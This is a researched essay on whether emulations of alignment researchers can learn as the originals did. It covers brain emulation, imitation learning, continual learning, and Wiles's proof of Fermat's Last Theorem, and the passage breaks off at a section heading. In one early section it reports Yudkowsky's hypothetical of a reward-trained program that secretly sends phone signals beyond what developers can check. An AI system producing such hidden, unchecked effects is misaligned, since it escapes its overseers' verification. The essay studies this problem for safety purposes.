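# Emulating a person who would have to learn and change to solve a new problem

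## Emulated researchers and why new problems change them

An emulation of a person is a system built to think or act as that person would. Engineers might someday make one by copying her brain in software. They can already make a rough one by taking a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and training or prompting it with what she has written and said. Some writers on AI safety have proposed having emulations of trusted researchers work on keeping advanced AI safe, reasoning that an exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as she is. The proposal is more complicated if the researcher never solved the problem herself, because people who solve hard new problems read, experiment, take advice and revise their views along the way, and are changed by the process. An emulation of the researcher as she was at the start would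 have to change too, or its builders would have to find a way to avoid this.

### Copying a brain and copying a record

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the standard description of the brain route in *Whole Brain Emulation*: scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its structure, and run the model on hardware good enough that it behaves essentially as the original did. They distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes that produce them. Their central hypothesis is that builders can do this with an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, without knowing how the brain gives rise to intelligence.

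In 2008 all this was theory. In a 2014 report, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg still described brain emulation as "far outside current capabilities" and acknowledged that it might not be feasible at all. According to Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to the subject, a group is preparing a substantially revised roadmap.

Imitating a person from the record they leave takes far fewer resources. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and survey answers, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions whose answers they had held back. In the 2026 revision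 of the study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, the copies picked the same answer as their originals on 72.8% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, compared with 60.4% when the model had only demographic facts. The participants themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the copies came fairly close to a realistic ceiling. But they were no better than the demographic version at predicting what people did in the economic games, and every item concerned an attitude, trait or choice that a person could produce on the spot without learning anything.

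### The case for emulated researchers

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them, and to find out whether the systems do. Their work includes interpretability, which means examining the inside of a trained system to learn how it produces its outputs, and oversight, which means designing ways for people to judge the actions of systems more capable than themselves. Much of this work is open-ended, with no agreed steps for making a system safe.

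AI could speed this work up, but then somebody has to trust that AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why that is hard in a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a developer rewards a system for producing a program that solves Rubik's Cube. The developer can run the program to see whether it solves the cube, but has no comparably simple way to check that it does nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A system under pressure to score well on what the developer can check may also produce things that the developer cannot check.

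Yudkowsky argued that an exact imitation of a human would escape this, because its outputs would have exactly the properties of the human's outputs. Such a copy "possesses exactly the same alignment properties as the human". He named Christiano as someone he would trust on those terms, even with temporary possession of "the keys to the universe".

Cole Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, treats a scanned, faster-running copy of a person as proof that a more capable agent can share the aims of a less capable one. Wyeth also expects alignment research to look much easier for people who can run themselves at, say, a hundred times the speed. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* describes a scenario closer to existing technology, in which developers give a capable model about ten episodes of further training to act exactly as a given alignment researcher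 would. They hope the model will then do interpretability work at great scale, distil what it finds and repeat the process until it can more or less reverse-engineer itself and hand over a version that people can easily make safe. This works only if the model still imitates the researcher accurately on work the researcher has not done.

The 2018 exchange brought out a weak point in the argument, which at its strongest depends on a more exact copy than either Yudkowsky or Christiano expected anyone to make soon. Yudkowsky thought it unclear how fast the guarantee weakens as the copy gets worse, and he thought exact copying harder than it sounds. Building a Go program that imitates the old master Shusaku so well that a scholar could not tell the difference is harder than building one that beats him. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but replied that his own plan did not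 depend on it.

A second weakness has had less attention. Wyeth argues that a copied brain should carry over to new tasks, since a person uses the same brain on them, but sets aside for the moment continual learning, the capacity to keep changing lastingly with experience. On a hard enough problem, most of what happens is continual learning.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, 1986 to 1994

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful case because he left a dated account of how he reached it. The theorem is the claim, which Pierre de Fermat wrote in a margin around 1637, that no nonzero whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A conjecture from the 1950s and 60s was that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers (a curve described by an equation such as y² = x³ − x) is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular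 form. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey argued that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve too unusual to be modular, and in the summer of 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved him right. After that, proving the conjecture for a large class of elliptic curves, the semistable ones, would also prove Fermat's theorem. According to the citation for Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize, mathematicians at the time widely thought the conjecture "completely inaccessible".

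In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles (1995) says he started work in the late summer of 1986, immediately on hearing of Ribet's result. He had spent several years on Iwasawa theory, which studies how certain arithmetic quantities behave up an infinite tower of number systems. He had also worked with Galois representations, which record the symmetries among an equation's solutions as matrices. So he "hoped rather naively" that the techniques of Iwasawa theory would apply, and even that he could get by with representations built on the prime number 2. After several months he saw that he should use 3 instead, because an existing theorem of Langlands and Tunnell then gave him a first step.

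Wiles spent much of the next five years learning mathematics and developing what he could not find. One paper led him to duality theorems by Poitou and Tate. In the late 1980s he translated the problem into the language of rings (systems in which one can add and multiply), using a theory of deformations that Barry Mazur was developing. Little work on that theory existed, so Wiles extended it himself. In the autumn of 1989 he gave a student, Ramakrishna, a missing piece to prove, which took two years. For a long time the translated problem looked no simpler than the original. The turning point came in the spring of 1991 from commutative algebra, the general theory of rings. A paper by Kunz and an account by Tate helped Wiles find a test that compared two quantities and could show when the two kinds of ring in his problem matched.

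In August 1991 he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach. He quickly became convinced that extending it was more promising than his own way of finishing the argument, so he put his own approach aside. By the autumn of 1992 he believed the extension worked. One case remained, and he unexpectedly solved it in May 1993 while reading another paper by Mazur. From 21 to 23 June he sketched the whole proof in three lectures in Cambridge.

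Then Nicholas Katz and Luc Illusie read the part that extended Flach's method, and their questions led Wiles to discover in the autumn that it was incomplete and possibly flawed. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994 to repair it, without success. In the spring they tried a different argument that used the prime 2 after all, but by the end of August that had stalled too. Taylor still thought the original might be reparable, so in September Wiles took one last look at it, if only to state precisely what was blocking him. On 19 September he saw that he could complete the approach he had dropped in 1991 by suitably generalising a result that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. Faltings (1995) wrote in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* that the joint paper "does not close this gap but circumvents it".

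Wiles had come across the ingredients of that last step over several years. The idea of choosing infinitely many special primes came from his own work on the Iwasawa conjecture, his subject when he started. He noticed that these primes mattered only in 1992, while trying to extend Flach's work, so that attempt contributed to the solution even though it was a detour. After Henri Darmon encouraged him to explain his old argument again, he switched it over to these primes "almost unconsciously" in a lecture at Princeton. Wiles thanks Darmon for the advice and admits that he ignored it at the time, though "it surely left its mark".

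Wiles wrote this from memory after he had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence of how his ideas arrived than a diary would be, but the outline is solid enough. He describes the final step as the end of a long process of replacing the methods of Iwasawa theory with something else. He was an expert in those methods when he started in 1986, and by 1994 he had learned to do without them.

### What an emulation made in 1986 would have needed

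Suppose someone had made an exact emulation of Wiles in the late summer of 1986 and asked it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It would have had his skill, his taste in problems and his knowledge of Iwasawa theory. If it could only respond as Wiles would have that summer, its best effort would probably have resembled his first months of work, when he tried to use the prime 2 with tools that did not suit the problem.

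Some of the mathematics the emulation lacked did not exist in 1986. *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* lists Flach's paper as published in 1992. Ramakrishna finished his piece in 1991, and de Shalit's result reached Wiles in 1993. A good enough emulation might have reinvented some of this given enough time, since the real Wiles invented a great deal. But in a sealed room, it would have had to produce by itself work that Wiles got from several other mathematicians. It would also have had no one like Katz or Illusie to question its proof, and without their questions Wiles might have gone on believing in a broken one.

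The emulation would have needed papers and colleagues, and they would have had to change it in lasting ways. Wiles read Kunz's paper some years before it became useful to him. He could use it in 1991 because by then he had recast his problem in a form to which it applied. If someone had handed him that paper or de Shalit's result in 1986, he would not have been able to use either.

### Starting person, update rule, environment, endpoint

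The example separates four things that the builder of an emulation can get right or wrong. One is the starting person, meaning the original at the moment of copying, including what she knew, could do and wanted. Starting fidelity is how closely the emulation matches her at that moment. Another is her update rule, which is whatever in her turns her present state and a new experience into her next state. When Wiles heard of Flach's construction, his update rule soon led him to give up an approach he had pursued for years. A more stubborn mathematician with the same knowledge and the same news might have kept at it. Update fidelity is how closely the emulation's way of changing matches the original's.

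The environment is what supplies the experiences: books, experimental results, colleagues, and enough time. The endpoint is the state the person is in when she has finished with the problem, including her concepts and aims as well as the solution she can write down. Between the starting person and the endpoint lies the trajectory, the sequence of states she passes through. In symbols, with s(t) for her state at step t, e(t) for the experience she has at that step and U for her update rule:

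s(t+1) = U(s(t), e(t))

Her update rule, U, determines her next state from her present state and present experience. If s(0) is Wiles in the late summer of 1986, then s(1) = U(s(0), e(0)), and s(2) = U(s(1), e(1)), which is the same as U(U(s(0), e(0)), e(1)). Repeating this to the last step shows that the final state depends on the starting person, the update rule, and all the experiences in order. The formula doesn't specify how much each of these matters. If U tends to shrink early differences, two quite different beginners will end up in similar states. If U magnifies them, a small error in copying s(0) will grow.

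The person also partly causes her own experiences. Wiles searched through commutative algebra because he had already turned his problem into one about rings, and Katz and Illusie asked their questions because there was a manuscript to read. Her experiences at step t depend on who she has become by then, so an emulation that drifts from the original's path will soon be reading different books as well. A builder therefore can't expect a fixed reading list to give the emulation the original's education.

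Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula of the same form in a footnote. Under their strict definition, a model that gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs is a simulation, and it is an emulation only if its internal dynamics are also the same. One level on their scale of success requires the full range of human learning capacity, and the next also requires most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. Neither level quite captures a person's own way of learning, which led Wiles from Flach's construction back to the approach he had abandoned.

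### Weights, training and imitation learning

Nobody has a scan of a mathematician's brain to run, so in practice the question is how much of this a neural network can reproduce. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. During training, the developers repeatedly give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They normally freeze the weights when training ends, so everyone who uses the model afterwards uses the same weights.

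Imitation learning trains a model to imitate somebody's behaviour. In Wyeth's outline, developers record the actions a person took in various circumstances, then train a model to predict those actions in those circumstances. The model's operators then let it do whatever it predicts she would do next. The first and largest stage of training a language model is imitation learning from a vast number of people, since the model learns to continue text they wrote. Developers can then make the model imitate one person by training it further on her work, or by describing her in the prompt without changing the weights, as Park and colleagues did in their main experiments. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights toward whatever earns a high score, and Yudkowsky's worry about the Rubik's Cube program concerns this kind of training.

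An imitation learner can only match what the record contains. For Wiles in 1986, the record would have been mostly published papers, which present finished arguments and leave out the wrong turns. The introduction to his 1995 paper is unusual because it describes some of them.

A model with frozen weights can still draw on new material in its input, such as a theorem and a page of notes. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text remains in the input. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, complains in *Guardian Angels* (2026) that the effect is also shallow. He argues that giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of someone's prose does not make it write like that person, and that spending an hour correcting a frozen model is a waste of time because the corrections never reach the weights. The essay describes an assistant that emulates a single user,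 "in the spirit of uploading", and keeps training on new material as it arrives. Gwern proposes this as a tool for productivity and security and says it will not solve the larger problems of alignment. The evidence is mostly his own experience with chatbots, but it is true that correcting a frozen model does not change its weights.

### Snapshots and learners

A snapshot emulation reproduces how the starting person responds but does not change lastingly with experience. In the notation above, its state stays at s(0). The copies that Park and colleagues made are snapshots, because they answer every question with the same model weights and the same interview in the prompt. The participants' own views may have changed over the following two weeks, which could explain some of their disagreement with their earlier answers.

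A learner emulation also reproduces how the person changes. It needs its own update rule, close enough to the person's that the same experiences would change it in the same way. A faithful brain emulation would automatically be a learner, because its builders have to copy the rules that alter a brain's connections. Making a language model into a learner emulation takes extra work, and people disagree about whether imitation can do that work at all. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes thinks language models are good at imitating "Joe today" but doubts that they can imitate how Joe grows into an expert in a field that does not exist yet.

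A snapshot of a trusted researcher as she is now is enough for many purposes, such as finding out what she would say about an existing proposal. It is of limited use for supplying the missing idea in a stalled field, which is closer to the problem Wiles faced in 1986. A system that supplies that idea has to include the learning she would do, substitute something for it, or predict its result.

To model the change that a new problem forces on a person, builders could try to copy the learning process itself, make do with many short-lived copies that leave each other notes, or train a system to jump straight to the finished learner. With any of these approaches, it's unclear whether a perfect copy of the starting person would settle where she ends up, and whether those who trusted her at the beginning would have reason to trust the person at the end. Wiles's story offers some support to both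 sides of the first question. The trick that completed the proof grew out of the work he was doing when he started, but it was no use to him until other people's mathematics had changed how he saw the problem.

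## Copying the learning process itself

The most direct design is a learner emulation that does the work itself, with access to the books and colleagues the researcher would have had. With a language model, the obvious way to capture her update rule, U, is to train the model to imitate her record, including the periods when she was learning. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that this will not work in practice. Several people replied, and a few experiments now provide evidence about who is right.

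### Byrnes's premises

Byrnes's first premise is that learning permanently changes a system's adjustable parameters so that its later actions will be better. His standard examples are the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error; AlphaZero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go and chess by playing itself; and the human brain. Each has one procedure for choosing the next action and another for changing the parameters. After a million games, AlphaZero has new ways of evaluating a position, not just better records. Byrnes thinks people who work on language models tend instead to treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years that turn a fifteen-year-old into a thirty-five-year-old expert. On this view, mastering a field takes an enormous number of parameter changes, with later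 ones building on earlier ones.

The next premise is that a trained imitator's weights are frozen. Suppose developers train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the moves a deep Q-network makes while learning the game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. They then freeze its weights and let it play the moves it predicts. From then on, the only things that change in the transformer are its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing an input.

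The last premise is that activations can't substitute for so many weight changes. A real deep Q-network might start to play in new ways over another ten million moves. Byrnes doesn't expect the frozen imitator to do this, so he thinks even a good copy of "Joe today" would not grow as Joe does.

He doesn't claim that this is impossible in principle. An ideal imitator could do it by Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible program, gives more weight to short ones, and discards those that conflict with the data. It would need unlimited computing power. Byrnes sets the two side by side:

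| | Ideal imitator | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates it can choose from | every computable algorithm | whatever a trained transformer can compute in one pass |
| What it has to match | the deep Q-network, including its rule for updating weights | the same |
| Where more and more data leads | to the deep Q-network itself | to the nearest thing a transformer pass can compute |

The ideal imitator finds the learning algorithm because that algorithm is among its candidates. The transformer would have to represent a different network, with its own structure and update method, within its fixed weights and run it for millions of steps. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will end up learning is to run it, using code that actually changes weights. He counts this as running a learner rather than imitating one.

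### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes considers a language model trained on text from which developers have removed linear algebra and everything that came out of it. The developers then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's input. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer tricky questions that the textbooks don't answer, and develop the subject further. He firmly predicts that it could not.

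His reason is that the concepts have to be learned in order. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't know matrix multiplication, which makes no sense to someone who has never heard of a matrix. A transformer produces each token of output in one forward pass, which runs the input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below. If understanding eigenvectors takes more consecutive steps than there are layers, one pass isn't enough. The next pass starts at the bottom with the same weights, so it processes the textbook "with fresh eyes".

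A human student with the same books would learn the material in weeks or months, because her brain changes as she reads. Her notes help, but Byrnes thinks they are incidental, because if she could send them back to herself before she started, her earlier self would still have to spend weeks learning it. Wiles's experience fits this description, since he read Kunz's paper years before he could use it.

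One commenter on the essay replied that current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token carries a result from the top layers back to the bottom, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text. A model that has worked out what a matrix does can write an explanation that its early layers can use on later passes. The commenter compared the stored activations for such a passage to updated weights, since the next pass can use either one. Reinforcement learning could also train the model to write explanations that its early layers can easily use.

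Byrnes answered that an explanation the model writes for itself is just more textbook material. The model must interpret the whole text again on each pass, and he doubts that any text exists from which a complete beginner could grasp eigenvectors in one pass. The commenter thought such a text might well exist for some model in the near future, and added that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch. Another reader agreed with Byrnes, arguing that human learning involves parameter changes with enormous serial depth and that compressing this into about ten steps of concept formation would be hopelessly inefficient.

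After this exchange, the last premise is narrower than it first looked. Byrnes accepts that a model with a scratchpad can in a trivial sense carry out any computation, including ones it doesn't understand. His claim is about what training will find and what would be practical to run. He goes too far in a footnote, where he says that replacing one forward pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning changes nothing, because the extra passes allow up to 10,000 times as many consecutive steps. But whatever the top layers work out still reaches the bottom layers only as written tokens. Short-lived copies that leave notes for one another depend on the same narrow channel. Neither side has proved whether it is too narrow for a new concept, so that has to be tested.

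### What activations can imitate

Byrnes allows that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates, and cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022), who showed how in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error. Take the simplest case, a model that predicts y as Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, and give it examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

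W = η(y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ)

and so the prediction for a new input x is

Wx = η[y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)]

The last line can be calculated without storing W, by adding up the example answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Transformers use attention to gather information from elsewhere in their input, and a simplified linear form of attention can compute exactly this sum. Another layer can take another step, using the errors that remain.

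Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on many random problems of this kind. The one-layer models learned essentially the calculation above, and deeper ones did somewhat better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A network with frozen weights can therefore act as if it had updated its weights on the examples it sees.

But a commenter on Byrnes's essay said that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its input. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had 96 layers. Ninety-six steps on a small linear model amount to far less learning than Wiles did in five years of reading, so on this evidence Byrnes is right about single passes. The limit doesn't settle what chains of reasoning can add.

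### Algorithm distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin et al., DeepMind, 2022) describes the experiment closest to Byrnes's Breakout example, and came out four years before his essay. The researchers tried to train a transformer to imitate learning itself. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of a family of related tasks and saved its whole history, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play. Then they trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the preceding history, with enough of that history in its input to cover several attempts. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks from the same family.

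In one task, an agent moved around a dark 9-by-9 grid, knowing only its own position, and got a reward when it reached an invisible goal. In another, it had to find a hidden key and then a hidden door. A third task was navigating a 3D maze that the agent saw as images, and a fourth was a slot-machine problem in which the good machines were mostly odd-numbered during training and mostly even-numbered in the test. The frozen transformer improved from one attempt to the next on the new tasks. A transformer trained only on the play of experts that had finished learning did much worse. When the researchers thinned out the histories so that they showed faster progress than the original algorithm had made, the transformer also learned faster than that algorithm.

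Critics of this apparent counterexample to Byrnes pointed out that the tasks are very simple and very similar. In the dark grid, a new task differs from an old one only in which of 81 cells holds the goal, which is about six bits of information. With the key and the door there are 6,561 combinations, or about thirteen bits. A frozen model could do well with one fixed strategy, such as searching until it finds the reward and then going straight back to it. That would be a useful skill, but not an update rule that could take the model beyond what its teacher had learned.

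Byrnes proposed distinguishing the two by training the imitator on recordings that stop well before the teacher has finished improving, then seeing whether the imitator keeps getting better past the point where the recordings end. A commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), by Kirsch and colleagues, as a case where an imitator had surpassed its teacher. But the relevant graph showed only the teacher's first 31 episodes, and the teacher had probably improved much further after that. The commenter conceded the point. The imitator in that study did adapt to tasks quite unlike its training task, though Byrnes doubted that the comparison there was fair.

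Only one very simple case in the discussion comes close to passing. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step, to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the commenter reports that the network kept learning sensibly up to step 100. The rule applies a short formula to a few running averages, so the network could plausibly recover all of it. Perhaps an imitator can learn an update rule that is simple enough, but a mathematician's presumably is not.

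### Wyeth's reply

Cole Wyeth, whose plan for alignment depends on imitation, agrees with Byrnes that learning in context without changing the weights probably won't be enough. He would use imitation as the training objective, but the trained system would learn as it runs, by changing its own weights or perhaps some equally rich store of activations, in the way the imitated human changes.

Byrnes restated this as a search: if developers can write down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings that includes human learning, they can look for the one whose behaviour matches Joe's. He granted that this would work in principle, but asked why Wyeth would need an elaborate alignment plan on top of it, since one could run a million copies of Joe at a hundred times normal speed and put them to work on the problem. Wyeth replied that imitating a human faithfully for a thousand years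 may be hard, that it isn't even clear what the correct behaviour would be because nobody has lived that long, and that many shorter runs in parallel would be expensive compared with other ways of getting the same capability.

Byrnes and Wyeth tried to make their disagreement concrete with a hypothetical chess example. AlphaZero trains by self-play to a rating of about 2500, grandmaster level, and stops. Developers then train a generic network on the entire record of its improvement. The question is whether that network could continue the improvement to 3500 with no weight updates and no self-play. Byrnes felt very strongly that it could not. Wyeth thought a future imitation learner could, if it had access to the same chess simulator and played about as many games.

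Gwern proposed a scheme for Go. A model would write out board positions and value estimates as text, look ahead through its best 14 or so moves, revise the estimates, and then update its weights to predict the revised estimates. Byrnes did not object, because the scheme includes a method for updating the weights, which was all he had been asking for.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. Byrnes calls building a system with the right learning machinery reverse-engineering the person, while Wyeth calls it imitation as long as matching the person is the only objective. The practical question is whether anyone can write down a suitable family of algorithms and search it. Byrnes notes that even ambitious automated searches over learning algorithms have covered spaces of about 100 bits, far less than the information in a learning algorithm's source code. Wyeth replies that AI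 companies need to solve continual learning anyway, and that imitation can start from whatever they develop.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than either of them suggests. A snapshot of a researcher can draw on everything she ever wrote, but her update rule can be inferred only from how she changed, and each person provides a single trajectory, most of it unrecorded. One commenter suggested learning update rules from the histories of thousands of learners, which for people might work better than using one life. The result would mostly capture how people in general learn, and the builders would still have to infer from little evidence how she differs.

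Wyeth argues that the system can be trusted because its only aim is to do what the human would do. That argument no longer holds if developers add a learning method with its own objective. Byrnes gives the example of an AI Pac-Man player trained on people who were kind to the ghosts. It would soon stop being kind once it started learning from its score.

### Models that stop at 1930

Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but some researchers have come fairly close by training language models only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Its training data contains nothing about digital computers, just as the data in Byrnes's experiment would contain nothing about matrices. The researchers gave a series of these old-text models randomly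 chosen Python functions as examples, then asked them to write new ones, with 100 tries at each problem. For comparison, they did the same with models of identical design trained on the modern web.

The old-text models did far worse. Their correct answers were all either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a slight change to one of the examples. In the best of these, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has some grasp of inverse functions. They also found that results improved slowly but steadily with model size.

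This is what Byrnes would predict, but it is a weak test of his claim. The models were small by current standards, and they were given example programs, whereas he imagined a textbook. The models trained on old text may also have learned about events after their cut-off dates. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had learned about the Roosevelt presidency, and the 13-billion-weight model picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because modern material slipped through the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a similar model, checks for this by measuring how surprising descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 are to such models. Surprise began to rise around each model's cut-off date and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that the filtering mostly works.

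Talkie has also been trained to program by changing its weights. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-coder* trained on 100,000 recorded attempts at software engineering tasks. It solved between 16 and 23 of 446 real software problems in each of five runs, an average of 4.48%. That score is low, but fixing real software is much harder than writing one-line functions. The two results aren't a controlled comparison, since 100,000 attempts is far more teaching than a handful of examples, and the figures come from the model's makers. They still fit Byrnes's argument, because substantial new competence came with weight changes.

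Modern models also have trouble with unfamiliar material, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *CL-bench* (February 2026) tests whether a model can learn something new from its input and apply it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, containing rules, procedures and specialist knowledge that could not have been in the models' training data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and stronger models have come out since. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) reported that twelve methods for improving this kind of learning gave limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt. It also traced about 17,500 individual requirements to their origins and found that 95.5% could be derived from the task or its context, most of them stated outright. Models may therefore fail because they overlook explicit requirements,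 which is a different fault from being unable to form a new concept.

### Changing weights in use

Developers choose to freeze a model's weights partly because neural networks tend to lose older abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured how far its general question-answering score fell. It fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA (which trains a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model), and by 11% when they updated only those slots of a memory layer that the new facts activated most.

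Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to read a document and immediately generate LoRA weights for the main model. These weights approximate the changes that training on the document would have made, so each document doesn't need a separate training run. The main model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its input. Commercial systems also already change between uses. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has retrained its coding model on data from real use as often as every five hours.

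When a commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA as evidence against him, Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they don't amount to what he means by real continual learning. The distinction is fair. Putting a document's contents into a model's weights is useful, but Wiles needed more than the contents of Flach's paper. He needed to see that it gave him a better route than his own, and later that his own had been better after all.

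*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, identifies a similar weakness. It argues that forgetting has become a smaller problem as models have grown, because new learning interferes less with what large pretrained networks already know. Cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier, remains weak. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better for it. Current models can often learn a task well within a single input, but there is no general recipe for carrying what they learned over to the next. The researcher thinks that combining existing techniques, such as written notes, retrieval, and training on the model's own inferences, may be enough. Otherwise, developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and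 what it learns in its weights, which animals don't have. The researcher adds that continual learning may not be strictly necessary for any particular goal, because a model that learns less efficiently than a mathematician may still reach new insights.

Solving continual learning would not be enough for an emulation, which must also change as the person would. These methods update a model by gradient descent on whatever text the developers select. Two researchers can come away from the same paper with different convictions, but a LoRA adapter generated from that paper reflects the network that generated it rather than how a particular person would respond. A model that starts as a good copy of Wiles and then trains on Flach's paper would learn Flach's construction, but nothing in the method would make it reconsider its own approach when Wiles would have. Its changes would match his only by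 luck unless someone trained for that, and nobody appears to have trained a system to match how one particular person changes.

### A guarantee for imitating someone who learns

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a theorem that applies to imitating a person who learns. An imitator and a human demonstrator act in an environment that never resets, and the demonstrator's behaviour can depend on the entire history. This allows for learning, because one function of the history can incorporate s(0), U and every experience so far.

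The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees her act. At each step it keeps only the models with the highest weights, and a threshold α determines how many. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead.

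Suppose two models are left. One predicts that she will read a paper with probability 0.7 and attempt a proof with probability 0.3, and the other predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it reads with probability 0.6, attempts a proof with probability 0.3, and hands her the decision with probability 0.1. As long as the true model is among the remaining models, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than she would. If θ is the probability of handing her the decision, then the total probability of any action, including when she decides, is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be if she had acted alone. Multiplying these factors over all the steps shows that no particular sequence of events becomes much more likely than it would have been with her alone, provided that θ stays small.

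Cohen and colleagues prove that θ becomes small. If the true model has prior weight w and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most a constant times |A|/(α³w). Because this sum is finite, requests for help must become rare. α has to be well below w to make it nearly certain that the true model never drops out of the leading group. From this they derive their main result, that if a disaster would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the imitator in her place.

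The guarantee assumes that her true model is on the list and that the imitator keeps weights for every model there, which for any realistic list is far beyond what a computer can do. The bound is also enormous. If it took only 100 bits to single out her way of thinking and learning, w would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With α no larger than that, the bound would be at least 2⁴⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁰. This is a worst case, and an actual imitator might need to ask far less, but a bound that large gives a developer no practical assurance.

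For emulated researchers, the theorem's most awkward requirement is that the demonstrator must be available to answer. It treats her as a function that takes any history and returns an action, but a real researcher must have lived through the history. Suppose an imitator of the 1986 Wiles works through several simulated years and then asks for help. It needs the answer Wiles would give after those years, when only the 1986 Wiles is available. He could read the imitator's notes, but by Byrnes's argument that wouldn't replace having done the learning. So the guarantee suits an imitator that works beside a researcher while she learns, gradually taking over more of her decisions. The main attraction of an emulation is that it can go further than the researcher has, and the guarantee doesn't cover that because no demonstrator can answer the imitator's questions.

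### Brains that keep changing

A brain emulation could copy a person's way of learning directly instead of recovering it by imitation, but its builders would need more than a wiring diagram. Synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, change in strength with use, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says this happens over anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. A working emulation would have to include the rules for these changes, the growth and loss of connections, and the chemical signals that affect when synapses change. Existing simulations are far from doing this. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from it that correctly predicted which neurons drive feeding. Its connection strengths are fixed, so it is what this report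 calls a snapshot. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and around half a billion synapses, along with recordings of activity in many of the neurons. As of 2026, no simulation built from a scan appears to have learned something as the scanned animal would have. A scan can show roughly how strong a synapse was when the animal died, but the rule for how it would have changed next has to come from experiments on living tissue.

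## Passing notes between short-lived copies

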